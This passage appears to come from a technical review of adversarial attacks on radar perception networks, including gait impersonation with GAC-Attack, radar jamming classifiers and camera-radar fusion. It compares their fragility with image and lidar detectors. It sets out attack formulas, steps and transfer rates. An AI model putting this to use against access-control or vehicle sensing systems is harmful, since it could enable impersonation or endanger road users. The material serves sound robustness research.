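$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+v_0\sin\theta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial v}.$$

TileMask used the same principle when it passed the gradient back from a range-angle map to the strength of each reflecting surface. In merged frames, the attacker could likewise shift the whole object along one path instead of moving each point separately.

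Such an attack has somewhat less freedom. In the parked car example, an angular limit of three standard errors, or 1.5 degrees, allows a sideways shift of about 0.52 m. If the velocity has to match the new angle exactly, the velocity limit of 0.3 m/s reduces the allowed angle change to 1.2 degrees, or 0.42 m. At this angle, the velocity of a stationary point therefore determines its direction slightly more accurately than the antennas do. This advantage disappears near straight ahead, where $\sin\theta$ is close to zero and changing the point's angle barely affects its velocity.

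An attacker can't use a gradient directly to choose which points to add or delete, because each point is either present or absent. On lidar, *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* ranks points by a saliency score and removes the critical ones. When a radar object has few points, the attacker can skip such approximations and try every possible deletion, since five points allow only 31. To add a point, the attacker could start with a copy of an existing one, as Xiang and colleagues did, and recalculate its velocity and RCS whenever it moves.

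### Large edits with little effect

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much altered radar points affect networks that also use a camera. They tested on nuScenes without using gradients and left the camera images unchanged. The strength of an edit was the percentage of points deleted, the percentage of false points added, or the error in a point's depth relative to its true depth. The table gives the mAP of two object detectors, CRN and RADIANT, at the strongest setting of each edit.

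| Radar points | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| 70% deleted | 0.559 | 0.370 |
| 50% false points added | 0.537 | 0.372 |
| Depth wrong by 200% | 0.530 | 0.365 |

These losses are small for such drastic edits. Adding 10 percent false points even raised the mAP slightly, to 0.582 for CRN and 0.386 for RADIANT. Zhou, Wu and colleagues conclude that radar attacks hardly affect object detection in these systems. They point out that the detectors rely mainly on the camera, usually keep only radar points that match a candidate object from the camera image, and give less weight to low-confidence points.

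The experiment used no gradient or search, so it doesn't show how the same detectors would respond to optimised edits. It resembles the random-noise controls in other studies, which often did little harm to networks that PGD defeated easily. The edits may also have been too large to be effective. A depth error of 200 percent can move a point from 20 to 60 m, where it no longer matches the object in the camera image and the detector is likely to discard it. At equal received power, the move would also raise the point's inferred RCS by 19 dB. An edit of a few standard errors would leave the point matched to the object, where it could still influence the estimated position and velocity.

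## 2026: Targeted attacks that must transfer to unknown networks

An attacker trying to fool a system that identifies people by how they walk may need it to name a particular authorised person, rather than just any wrong person, and often won't have the network's weights. In 2026 Yang and Yang tested attacks under both conditions and proposed a new one, GAC-Attack. Earlier targeted attacks on gesture recognition had transferred between different architectures in 18 to 38 percent of cases, but those networks often misread clean recordings, while the gait networks in the 2026 study were far more accurate.

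### Six walkers and seven networks

Six people walked towards and away from an ultra-wideband radar indoors, ten times each. The radar sent 368 pulses per second at 3.1 to 4.8 GHz. Yang and Yang cut the recordings into overlapping one-second pieces, each about as long as one stride, and turned them into colour spectrograms. This gave 4,755 images, 3,965 for training and 790 for testing and attacking. A smaller set of 835 images shows six people walking, punching, jumping, crawling, sneaking and running. In both sets, the network has to identify the person rather than the action.

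The researchers trained seven networks on each dataset. ResNet50, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGGNet16 are general image classifiers. The other three come from radar research: MSF-Net was designed to identify people, and MF-CNN and Deform-DCGAN were designed to recognise hand gestures. Each of the seven classified 95 to 99 percent of clean gait images correctly.

Each of the seven networks served in turn as the surrogate, and the perturbations computed on it were tested on all seven. The budget was $\varepsilon = 16/255$ per colour channel, which doesn't convert exactly to decibels.

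### How GAC-Attack chooses its steps

The starting point is MI-FGSM, a version of BIM with momentum. At each of 200 steps, the attack scales the new gradient $g_k$ to length 1 and adds it to the sum of all earlier ones:

$$M_k = M_{k-1}+\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_2},\qquad x_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(M_k)\big),\qquad \alpha=\tfrac{2}{255}.$$

The published pseudo-code adds the step instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss for the target person. Eight steps in the same direction use up the budget, so most of the 200 steps refine the perturbation. Momentum keeps a single misleading gradient from diverting the attack.

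The loss has two terms. Let $m_C$ be the probability that the surrogate assigns to person $C$, and $q_C$ the probability it typically assigns to that person when shown clean pictures of the target $t$. The values $q_C$ are called soft labels, and they record which people the surrogate finds similar to the target. Both sets of probabilities are smoothed with a temperature of 1.5. The loss is

$$L_t=-\ln m_t-\lambda\sum_C \ln q_C\,\ln m_C,\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

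An ordinary soft-label loss would use $q_C$ as the weight, but this one uses $-\ln q_C$. Suppose the soft labels are 0.90 for the target, 0.06 for a similar person and 0.01 for each of the other four. The ordinary loss would put 90% of the weight on the target, while the logarithmic weights are 0.1, 2.8 and 4.6, which put nearly all of it on the other five people. Once the target leads, lowering this loss keeps pushing their probabilities down, while the gradient of the first term fades. The people least like the target get the largest weights under this formula, although Yang and Yang say the logarithm makes the attack separate similar people more carefully.

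Next, the attack picks a random person $r$ other than the target, computes the loss $L_r$ that would make $r$ the target, and subtracts its direction:

$$g_k=\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L_r}{\|\nabla L_r\|_2}.$$

This moves the picture away from $r$ as well as towards $t$. It is meant to stop the attack from drifting to a third person whose gait resembles the target's.

Every 20th step, the attack also adds random noise to $M_k$, partly parallel and partly perpendicular to it. The parallel part can have little effect because the step depends on the signs of $M_k$'s entries, which change only if the noise is strong enough to reverse the whole vector. Otherwise, it just lengthens or shortens $M_k$.

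The last component is cropping. The attack takes the previous gradient, keeps the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel, and marks the pixels above a threshold. It ranks the connected regions of marked pixels by their total gradient and cuts a rectangle around the strongest pixel in each of the top three. Background colour fills the rest of the picture. The surrogate processes the three crops and the full picture, and $L$ combines their losses. A perturbation that works on the crops should depend less on how one network combines distant parts of the picture.

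The size of each crop depends on how widely the gradient is spread, measured by its entropy. For a picture $H$ rows high, the crop's share of the height is the gradient's entropy across the rows, divided by $\ln H$. This rule produces large crops. If the gradient is spread evenly over only 10 of 224 rows, the crop covers $\ln 10/\ln 224$, or 43 percent, of the height. If it is spread evenly over 56 rows, the crop covers 74 percent.

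### What each part adds

Yang and Yang removed parts of the attack and measured the average success rate on the gait pictures.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| MI-FGSM alone | 20.5% |
| MI-FGSM with cropping | 25.4% |
| MI-FGSM with cropping and noise | 28.6% |
| All parts except cropping | 30.9% |
| All parts except soft labels | 31.5% |
| All parts, with ordinary soft-label weights | 31.7% |
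| All parts except the subtracted gradient | 33.5% |
| All parts, with one crop instead of three | 33.9% |
| All parts except noise | 34.5% |
| Complete attack | 35.5% |

Cropping and the soft-label term matter most. Removing cropping loses 4.6 percentage points and removing the soft-label term loses 4.0, compared with 2.0 for the subtracted gradient and 1.0 for the noise. But soft labels with ordinary weights add only 0.2 points, so information about which classes resemble each other hardly helps by itself. The gain comes from the logarithmic weights, perhaps because they continue to strengthen the attack after it has fooled the surrogate. Weights based on the square root or the reciprocal of $q_C$ scored lower, at 32.7 and 33.3 percent.

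### Success on networks that did not supply the gradient

All these averages include white-box attacks on the surrogate itself, which nearly always succeed. The full matrix for the gait pictures shows these separately from attacks on other networks. Each row is a surrogate, each column is a network under attack, and each entry is a success rate in percent.

| Surrogate | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | DenseNet | VGGNet | MSF-Net | Deform-DCGAN | MF-CNN |
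|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100 | 71.3 | 62.5 | 44.2 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 16.3 |
| ResNet18 | 61.0 | 100 | 67.5 | 43.7 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 41.3 | 41.0 | 100 | 29.5 | 12.2 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| VGGNet16 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 38.4 | 100 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| MSF-Net | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 97.6 | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| Deform-DCGAN | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 21.4 | 100 | 33.5 |
| MF-CNN | 24.2 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 23.5 | 33.0 | 97.3 |

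Without the diagonal, GAC-Attack's average over the 42 pairs of different networks falls from 35.5 to 24.5 percent. (The row for MF-CNN averages 35.5 percent, but the paper's summary lists 37.4. If the summary is right, the transfer average is 24.8.) The strongest of the seven rival attacks, a dynamic-loss method called Dl, falls from 28.5 to 17.6 percent. GAC-Attack therefore still leads by 7 points, which is a larger relative lead than in the published averages.

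That lead varies widely. The next table groups the pairs by type of network and adds CFM, a competing method that mixes features of clean pictures into the computation.

| Surrogate → network under attack | Pairs | GAC-Attack | Dl | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image → another image network | 12 | 46.0% | 28.7% | 14.9% |
| Image → radar network | 12 | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Radar → image network | 12 | 9.7% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
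| Radar → another radar network | 6 | 30.1% | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| All | 42 | 24.5% | 17.6% | 14.8% |

GAC-Attack transfers between image networks much better than the other attacks do, but it has no advantage against radar networks, even though it was designed around the structure of micro-Doppler spectrograms. Over the 18 pairs in which a radar network is the victim, its average success rate is 20.1 percent, compared with 20.2 for Dl and 22.8 for CFM. Yang and Yang attribute the weak transfer between image and radar networks to differences in architecture and training aims, which lead the networks to represent the pictures differently. If the image networks all started from weights learned on photographs, as is common, that would also help perturbations transfer between them.

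It isn't clear that the attacks on radar networks steer answers towards the chosen person. Attacks transferred from image to radar networks hit the target in 15.1 percent of cases on average. With six people, a perturbation that made the network answer at random would do so in 17 percent of cases, and one that made it pick a random wrong person would do so in 20 percent. The share of answers that changed at all would settle this, since 15 percent would be good evidence of steering if only 20 percent of answers had changed. Between image networks, the success rate of 46 percent is too high to be explained by random answers.

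GAC-Attack's gain in transfer from radar to image networks comes almost entirely from using MF-CNN as the surrogate. With that surrogate, GAC-Attack fooled the image networks in 21 to 26 percent of cases, and Dl in only 2 to 6 percent. But even with access to MF-CNN's gradient, Dl fooled MF-CNN itself in only 64.4 percent of cases, compared with 97.3 percent for GAC-Attack. An attack that often fails on its own surrogate is unlikely to transfer well. Yang and Yang also tuned GAC-Attack on the gait data but ran the rival attacks with the settings from their original papers, so some of the rivals might do better with similar tuning.

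GAC-Attack also needs more computation. Each image took 1.2 seconds with ResNet18 as the surrogate and 4.9 seconds with DenseNet121, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 seconds for Dl. A test with equal computing time would show how much of GAC-Attack's lead comes from its design rather than from the extra computation.

On the six-action pictures, GAC-Attack averaged 32.1 percent and CFM, the best rival there, averaged 28.1. Both averages again include attacks on the surrogates. The exact transfer average for GAC-Attack isn't available because the matrix printed for this set is a copy of the gait matrix for the version without cropping. It must be at least about 21 percent, the figure if every white-box attack succeeded, compared with 16.3 for CFM. The misplaced matrix does allow a comparison that was missing for the gait pictures, where cropping raised success on different networks from 20.1 to 24.5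 percent.

### Larger budgets and added noise

Yang and Yang repeated the gait attack with five budgets. The middle column shows their results averaged over the seven surrogates. The last column shows the lowest average for networks other than the surrogate that fits the published figures, calculated by assuming that every attack on the surrogate succeeded.

| Budget | Average, surrogate included | Different networks, at least |
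|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 21.4% | 8% |
| 12/255 | 29.6% | 18% |
| 16/255 | 35.5% | 25% |
| 20/255 | 39.6% | 30% |
| 32/255 | 42.2% | 33% |

The published averages double from the smallest perturbation budget to the largest, but transfer may quadruple, so it depends on the budget more than the averages suggest. Most of the gain comes at the smaller budgets, and doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 adds only about 8 points. A larger perturbation helps little when the networks are mismatched. With Deform-DCGAN as the surrogate, the average rose only from 23.7 to 28.8 percent.

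They also added noise to the finished adversarial pictures. The average stayed at 35.6 percent with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB and 35.8 percent at 20 dB, then fell to 32.5 percent at 10 dB. If these ratios refer to pixel values, the noise at 10 dB would have a standard deviation of about a third of the picture's root-mean-square value, which would exceed 16/255 in all but very dark pictures. The average still fell by only about 3 points, because random changes largely cancel.

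This doesn't show that the perturbation would survive in a noisy radar. Receiver noise enters before the Fourier transform and the logarithm, so it alters weak cells far more than strong ones. The noise may also have caused some errors by itself. Yang and Yang suggest this as the reason for the slight rise at 20 and 30 dB.

### What six people on a straight path can show

The one-second pieces overlap heavily. If each of the 120 walks covered about 10 m at an ordinary pace, the recordings total about 15 minutes, so each second appears in about five pictures. Yang and Yang took test pictures at regular intervals from the same walks as the training pictures. Many test pictures therefore have near-copies in the training set.

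To check the effect, they trained networks on the first eight groups of recordings and tested them on the last two. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95–99 percent to 72–84 percent. The original networks had evidently learned to recognise particular walks as well as particular people.

The attacks succeeded more often on this split. GAC-Attack averaged 46.8 percent, Dl 36.7 and CFM 31.0, including results on the surrogates. Part of the rise comes from the networks' ordinary errors. They now misread 21 percent of clean pictures on average, and if those errors fell evenly on the five wrong people, about 4 percent of pictures would receive the target's name without any attack. Networks with less confidence in the right answer should also be easier to push towards a wrong one. The three attacks rank in the same order on both splits, so the ranking is fairly robust, but the absolute rates are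 not, because they depend on how well the victim recognises people in clean pictures.

Only the network's design and weights were unknown to the attacker. The surrogate and victim networks were trained on the same pictures, and the soft labels require clean pictures of the person being imitated. Someone trying to impersonate a colleague might record that colleague's walk, but would be unlikely to have the system's training data. The operator of such a system would also want it to reject strangers, whereas these networks always choose one of six known people.

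Adding more people would change the task in ways that are hard to predict. Attacks would hit the intended target by chance less often, and there would be more people with similar gaits whom an attack could match by mistake. The averages probably also hide differences in success among the 30 combinations of walker and target.

Everyone in the gait set walked along the radar's line of sight. Walking at the same speed at 60 degrees to that line halves the radial velocity, and so the height of the spectrogram. Yang and Yang leave such paths to later work. The MAD dataset has suitable recordings, with 100 people performing ten activities at labelled angles. Chelouche and colleagues use it and split it so that no person appears in both the training and test data.

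### Transfer on raw signals and Wi-Fi

Breaking up the input also works on signals that have not been turned into pictures. Xing and colleagues attacked nine networks that recognise ten types of radar jamming from 2,000 complex samples. At each step, their attack randomly cuts the signal into three pieces, shifts each slightly in time, and either adds noise to it or rotates its phase. It then averages the gradient over ten such versions. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and the average success rates exclude the surrogate network.

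Perturbations transferred in 67.0 percent of cases, compared with 56.7 percent for the best competing method. Without the cuts, the rate was 47.3 percent. In a separate comparison with plain MI-FGSM, the method raised transfer from 43.9 to 67.5 percent but lowered white-box success on the surrogate from 93.1 to 85.0 percent.

Transfer also depended on architecture here. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks fooled recurrent networks, which process a signal in sequence, in 76.9 percent of cases. They fooled Transformers, which compare all parts of a signal with one another, in only 52.7 percent. The signals were simulated. The attacks were also untargeted, which makes them easier than impersonation.

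*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* is a closer parallel to gait impersonation, though it uses Wi-Fi signals instead of radar. Its networks identify 14 people in one dataset and 5 in another. Targeted perturbations with nearly a third of the signal's energy transferred in 1.7 and 0.1 percent of cases. Even attackers who had the network's weights succeeded in only 17.6 and 13.4 percent of cases, so few attacks could be expected to transfer. Untargeted attacks on activity recognition, with the same energy limit, transferred in 14.5 and 22.1 percent of cases.

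For synthetic aperture radar images, *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (2025) reportedly introduced the first targeted transfer attack. *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and Cai, 2025) measured how much accuracy the networks lost, not how often they chose the attacker's intended class. Its attack reduced their accuracy to 8.96 percent on average.

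## How attack success compares with images and lidar

White-box attacks on radar networks succeed almost every time, while attacks transferred from another network have success rates from about 15 to more than 60 percent. Judging whether radar networks are unusually fragile requires comparing these rates with results for photographs and for lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns much denser point clouds than radar. Few published experiments are similar enough for a direct comparison.

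### What has to match

To compare attack success across radar, images and lidar, the attackers must have the same knowledge and goal, and the networks should have a similar number of classes and similar accuracy without an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for one type of image network trained the same way on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 86.4 percent of the pictures correctly without an attack and 48.1 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-100, those figures were 61.1 and 22.1 percent. An untargeted success rate on six radar classes is therefore hard to compare with one on hundreds of image classes.

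Targeted attacks are harder when there are more classes. Yang and Yang's perturbations transferred from image networks to radar networks in 15 percent of cases, which is no better than chance when the classes are six people. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the same rate would be 150 times chance.

The attack must also be strong. The CIFAR-10 network above kept 60.4 percent accuracy under single-step FGSM, so a test with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by 12 percentage points. A test also needs random noise of equal energy as a control.

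Finally, the perturbation sizes need comparable units. The white-box BIM perturbations that Ozbulak and colleagues computed for gesture recordings on their 3D-CNN had a median $\ell_2$ norm of 0.79. A common $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. By this measure the gesture perturbations are 1.6 times as large, which makes the gesture network look harder to fool. But a gesture recording has 504,000 values and a CIFAR-10 picture only 3,072, so the root-mean-square changes per value are

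$$\frac{0.79}{\sqrt{504{,}000}}\approx0.0011\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3{,}072}}\approx0.0090.$$

Measured per value, the gesture perturbations are only an eighth as large, so the gesture network now looks easier to fool. Neither unit gives a fair comparison, because an attack gains from every additional value it can change.

### Photographs

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models there for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100, both with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet with 4/255. The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a short list of results, is 71.1 percent, so leading models keep at least that much. A leaderboard snapshot from March 2026 in *Auto-ART* (2026) includes older models that keep 63 to 66 percent. On CIFAR-100, the networks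 ranked 28th to 32nd keep 28 to 29 percent.

These networks were trained to resist attacks, usually on adversarial examples. An ordinary image network loses nearly all its accuracy at the same budgets. Most of the radar networks that researchers have attacked had ordinary training, so the appropriate comparison for their failures is the near-zero accuracy of ordinary image networks, not the 71 percent.

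Czerkawski and colleagues defended two radar spectrogram classifiers by training them on PGD perturbations. The classifiers were then 20 and 40 percent accurate under PGD. That is well below the best CIFAR-10 results, but the scale of their 0.1 perturbation limit is unknown, so the attacks can't be directly compared in strength. They also had only about 876 training recordings, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and some leaderboard entries add a million synthetic ones.

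### Lidar detectors

Lidar researchers often report the mAP ratio, the share of a detector's normal mAP that remains under attack. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, measured it for eight detectors on the driving dataset KITTI. They used PGD to move points by up to 10 cm, deleted the 2 percent of points with the most influence on the loss, or added 164 points within 30 cm of influential ones. For moved points, the table also shows each detector's mAP ratio under the most damaging perturbation computed on any of the other seven.

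| Detector | Moved, own gradient | Moved, another detector's gradient | 2% deleted | 164 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 71% | 50% | 68% | 86% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80% | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| PDV | 62% | 60% | 48% | 64% |
| PointPillars | 7% | 80% | 65% | 90% |
| Part-A² | 75% | 53% | 65% | 93% |
| PV-RCNN | 50% | 51% | 63% | 91% |
| 3DSSD | 19% | 56% | 58% | 68% |
| PointRCNN | 14% | 57% | 68% | 73% |

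Moving points did the most damage on average, leaving the detectors with 47 percent of their original mAP, compared with 63 percent after deleting points and 82 percent after adding them. But the detectors differ too much for any single figure to represent lidar.

Some of the high values reflect a weak attack, so they are a poor measure of how robust the detectors are. SECOND, Voxel-RCNN, PDV and Part-A² all lost more accuracy to perturbations generated on PointRCNN, which reads the points directly, than to those generated on themselves. All four sort points into voxels, and the gradient doesn't account for a point that crosses into a neighbouring voxel. On SECOND, following the gradient left 94 percent of the mAP, while moving every point the opposite way left 71 percent. Zhang, Hou and Yuan therefore used the reversed direction for voxel detectors.

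PointPillars sorts points into vertical columns and kept only 7 percent. Zhang, Hou and Yuan traced this to two values it uses to describe each point: the distances to the column's centre and to the average position of the column's points. Without those distances, it kept 64 percent. A shift of 10 cm is tiny compared with a point's absolute position but large compared with its distances inside a narrow column. Radar detectors that sort points into columns may have the same weakness if they use the same distances.

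*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on KITTI. With a 10 cm limit, PointPillars kept 10.6 percent of its mAP and SECOND kept 65.5 percent. With a 5 cm limit, they kept 33.0 and 90.9 percent. A gradient-free attack that added 20 points near each object, using at most 1,000 queries, lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.4 to 52.5 percent.

They also attacked LENet, a network that assigns a class to every part of a lidar scan. PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 lowered its mean intersection over union from 64.7 to 38.3 percent, but a random search with the same limit and no gradients lowered it to 19.5 percent. An attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it, so this PGD attack was probably too weak. It took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the limit, so it could change a value by the full 0.3 only if every step moved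 that value in the same direction.

In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) added simulated water mist or smoke around cars and fooled most detectors in more than 80 percent of cases. They didn't limit how far the lidar points could change, so the result is little evidence of how sensitive the detectors are to small edits.

### Falsifying the car's trajectory

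An attacker can also move lidar points without editing them. A lidar that scans 20 times a second needs 0.05 seconds for a full circle, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m. Software corrects the resulting distortion using the car's estimated trajectory. If $P_n$ contains the points from part $n$ of the scan and $T_n$ describes the car's estimated position and orientation at that moment, the corrected cloud is

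$$P=[\,T_0P_0,\ T_1P_1,\ \dots,\ T_{N-1}P_{N-1}\,].$$

Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, passed the gradient back through this formula and used PGD to falsify the trajectory. They attacked PointRCNN on nuScenes. Before the attack, its average precision (AP) for easily visible cars was 47.4 percent. The table shows the AP after optimised changes and after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the limit.

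| What changes | Limit | AP, optimised | AP, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual points | 10 cm | 16.4% | 30.1% |
| Car's position | 10 cm | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Car's orientation | 0.01 | 2.4% | 12.3% |
| Position and orientation | both limits | 0.2% | 5.7% |

Random errors in the car's position account for 30.4 of the 35.7 percentage points that the optimised position attack removes. Without the noise control, one might attribute nearly all of the damage to the gradient. Orientation has a stronger effect partly because of the units, since a change of 0.01 in orientation shifts a point 30 m away by roughly 30 cm.

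The perturbations also transferred to a version of PointPillars, lowering its mAP over ten classes from 35.4 to 14.8 percent. Radar software that merges several frames also relies on the car's trajectory, so an attacker could attack it in the same way. A position error of 10 cm would matter less for radar if the sensor's own range error is about that large.

### Colour compared with coordinates

An attacker may find a radar point's velocity or RCS easier to exploit than its position. *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes a related comparison between position and colour. The attacks target ResGCN-28, a network that assigns one of 13 classes to each point in a scanned room. Each input has 4,096 points, of which the network normally labels 85.9 percent correctly.

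| Attributes changed | Points changed, PGD | Accuracy, PGD | Points changed, C&W | Accuracy, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,130 | 12.1% | 1,635 | 9.0% |
| Coordinates | 2,994 | 16.5% | 4,065 | 27.6% |
| Both | 2,407 | 31.1% | 2,519 | 12.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that colour is more vulnerable than coordinates. They explain that the network groups each point with its nearest neighbours, so moving a point also changes the groups, while changing its colour does not. After a coordinate attack, more than 88 percent of the neighbours had changed, which makes the effect of each attack step hard to predict.

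The comparison counts how many points changed but not by how much, so a shift of a millimetre counts the same as one of a metre. Attacks that changed both colour and coordinates did worse than attacks that changed only colour, even though an attacker allowed to change both could leave the coordinates alone and do just as well. Xu and colleagues found that the updates to colour and coordinates could offset each other. The table's results therefore depend on both how well these searches work and how much the network relies on each attribute.

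Xu and colleagues' explanation should partly apply to radar. If a radar network groups points by position, changing velocity or RCS leaves the groups intact and gives the attacker a more reliable gradient. But the velocities of points on a rigid object are tied together, unlike the colours of neighbouring points, which can vary freely. The nearest lidar equivalent of RCS is reflection intensity, which *LiDAttack* (2024) lists among the attributes attacks can alter, but Xu and colleagues attacked only colour and coordinates. Their ranking is a reason to test velocity and RCS separately, but it doesn't show which is weaker.

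### The figures side by side

The table below lists the main radar results alongside those for photographs and other point clouds. Unless otherwise noted, the attacker had full access to the network. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Data and attack | Before attack | Limit or size of change | Under attack | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar gestures, 6 classes, targeted (Ozbulak and colleagues) | 72–74% correct | median $\ell_\infty$ 0.003 | target reached in 100% | – |
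| Radar activities, 6 classes, untargeted (Czerkawski and colleagues) | 86–89% correct | 0.1, scale unknown | 0% correct | – |
| Radar echoes, 4 classes, untargeted (Guesmi and Alouani) | 99% correct | 0.002 | 7% correct | – |
| The same echoes, one universal perturbation | 99% correct | 0.02 | 46% correct | 83% correct |
| Radar activities, universal and targeted (Xie and colleagues) | – | – | target reached in over 90% | – |
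| Radar range-angle maps, hiding a car (Zhu and colleagues) | found in 93% of frames | 0.06 m² of tiles | found in 8% | random boards hid it in 7% |
| Radar gait, 6 people, targeted (Yang and Yang) | 95–99% correct | 16/255 | target reached in 97–100%; 24.5% on other networks | – |
| Radar jamming, 10 classes, untargeted, other networks (Xing and colleagues) | – | 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 67% errors | – |
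| CIFAR-10 photographs, defended network (*Auto-ART*) | 89% correct | 8/255 | 66% correct | – |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, defended networks (RobustBench) | 57–62% correct | 8/255 | 28–29% correct | – |
| Lidar, PointPillars (Gkillas and colleagues) | 100% of mAP | 10 cm | 11% of mAP | – |
| Lidar, SECOND (Gkillas and colleagues) | 100% of mAP | 10 cm | 65% of mAP | – |
| Lidar, false car position (Li, Wen and colleagues) | AP 47% | 10 cm | AP 12% | AP 17% |
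| Room scans, colour only (Xu and colleagues) | 86% correct | average $\ell_2$ 4.3 | 7% correct | 82% correct |

No radar row matches an image or lidar row on every condition. The closest match is between untargeted transfer attacks. Czerkawski and colleagues' two radar classifiers fell to 39 and 41 percent accuracy when each was attacked with perturbations computed on the other. PointNet++ fell to 39 percent when attacked with colour changes computed on ResGCN-28. Without an attack, all three networks were between 83 and 89 percent accurate. The similar accuracies under attack may be a coincidence, since the two perturbation budgets have no common unit.

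### Several sensors in the same scene

A direct test would attack radar, camera and lidar networks on the same scenes with matched budgets. Literature searches found no such study, although the nuScenes dataset contains synchronised recordings from all three sensors.

The closest comparison comes from Zhou, Wu and colleagues, who studied networks that combine a camera with radar. Even drastic edits to the radar points hardly affected their object detectors. In separate tests, they degraded only the camera image, using blur or a simulated lens. The strongest Gaussian blur lowered the mAP of the detector CRN by 25 percent, from 0.473 to 0.353, while the most damaging radar edit lowered it by 8 percent. The difference was larger for networks that estimate depth. Blur made the average error of one of them five times as large, while radar depths that were wrong by 200 percent raised it by only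 13 percent.

There is no common scale for comparing a blur with a depth error, and neither attack used gradients. CRN's mAP without an attack was 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests, so the two sets of tests may also have used different frames or settings.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) reports a similar imbalance for a detector that combines a camera with lidar. Attacks on the lidar input alone were very weak, and the image input was much less robust. Detectors that use only lidar can still lose most of their precision under attack, as PointPillars did, so a sensor's small influence in a combined system doesn't show that a network using only that sensor is safe.

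### Fragility, small datasets and sparse points

White-box attacks make ordinary radar and image networks fail almost completely, which is consistent with the two being equally fragile. Random changes usually did much less damage where researchers tested them. Success rates near 100 percent can't show which kind of network is more fragile. Ranking them would require measuring the smallest successful change for each input, relative to the signal or its normal variation.

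Small models are unlikely to be the main cause of these failures. The gesture networks ranged from 0.65 to 17.8 million parameters, and BIM fooled all of them every time. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found no clear effect of model size on lidar detectors. Small datasets can't fully explain the failures either, because image networks trained on more than a million photographs also fail. Small datasets may still explain why adversarial training recovered so little accuracy on spectrograms, and they make absolute success rates unreliable, as Yang and Yang's test on separate gait recordings showed.

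Several lidar results suggest that sparse data are easier to attack. With perturbations limited to 10 cm, the detector PDV kept 62 percent of its mAP on KITTI but 84 percent on the denser Waymo dataset. Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute this to Waymo's higher resolution, but Waymo also has 158,361 training frames to KITTI's 3,712, which could explain the difference too. In the transferred trajectory attack, AP fell by 72 percent for pedestrians and 44 percent for cars. Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that small objects suffer more because they have fewer points. The same shift is also larger relative to a pedestrian's width than to a car's.

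Having fewer points to move makes subtle attacks harder, though. *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2020) limited how many of a shape's 1,024 points an attack could move. On PointNet, moving one point changed the answer in 25 percent of cases, moving 10 changed it in 62 percent and moving 150 changed it in 97 percent. Random movements of the same numbers of points, with a similar or larger $\ell_2$ norm, changed it in 12 to 18 percent. But the single point moved by 1.68 units on average, which would take it outside the object if the shapes had a radius of about 1, as in the experiments of Xiang and colleagues. In those experiments, when the attack could move every point, a total norm of 0.30 was enough to produce a chosen class every time.

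Measurement error also affects the comparison between radar and lidar. A shift of 10 cm is five times the error of a lidar that measures distance to within 2 cm, but only equal to the error of a radar with a range error of 10 cm. Withstanding that shift is therefore an easier test for the radar network than for the lidar network.

The evidence on whether sparsity protects against small shifts is mixed, and lidar data could help settle it. Waymo groups objects with one to five lidar points separately from those with more, and a radar may get similarly few points from a distant pedestrian. Attacking both groups with the same limits would compare sparse and dense objects without changing the sensor, the network or the training data, although the sparse objects would also tend to be farther away or partly hidden.
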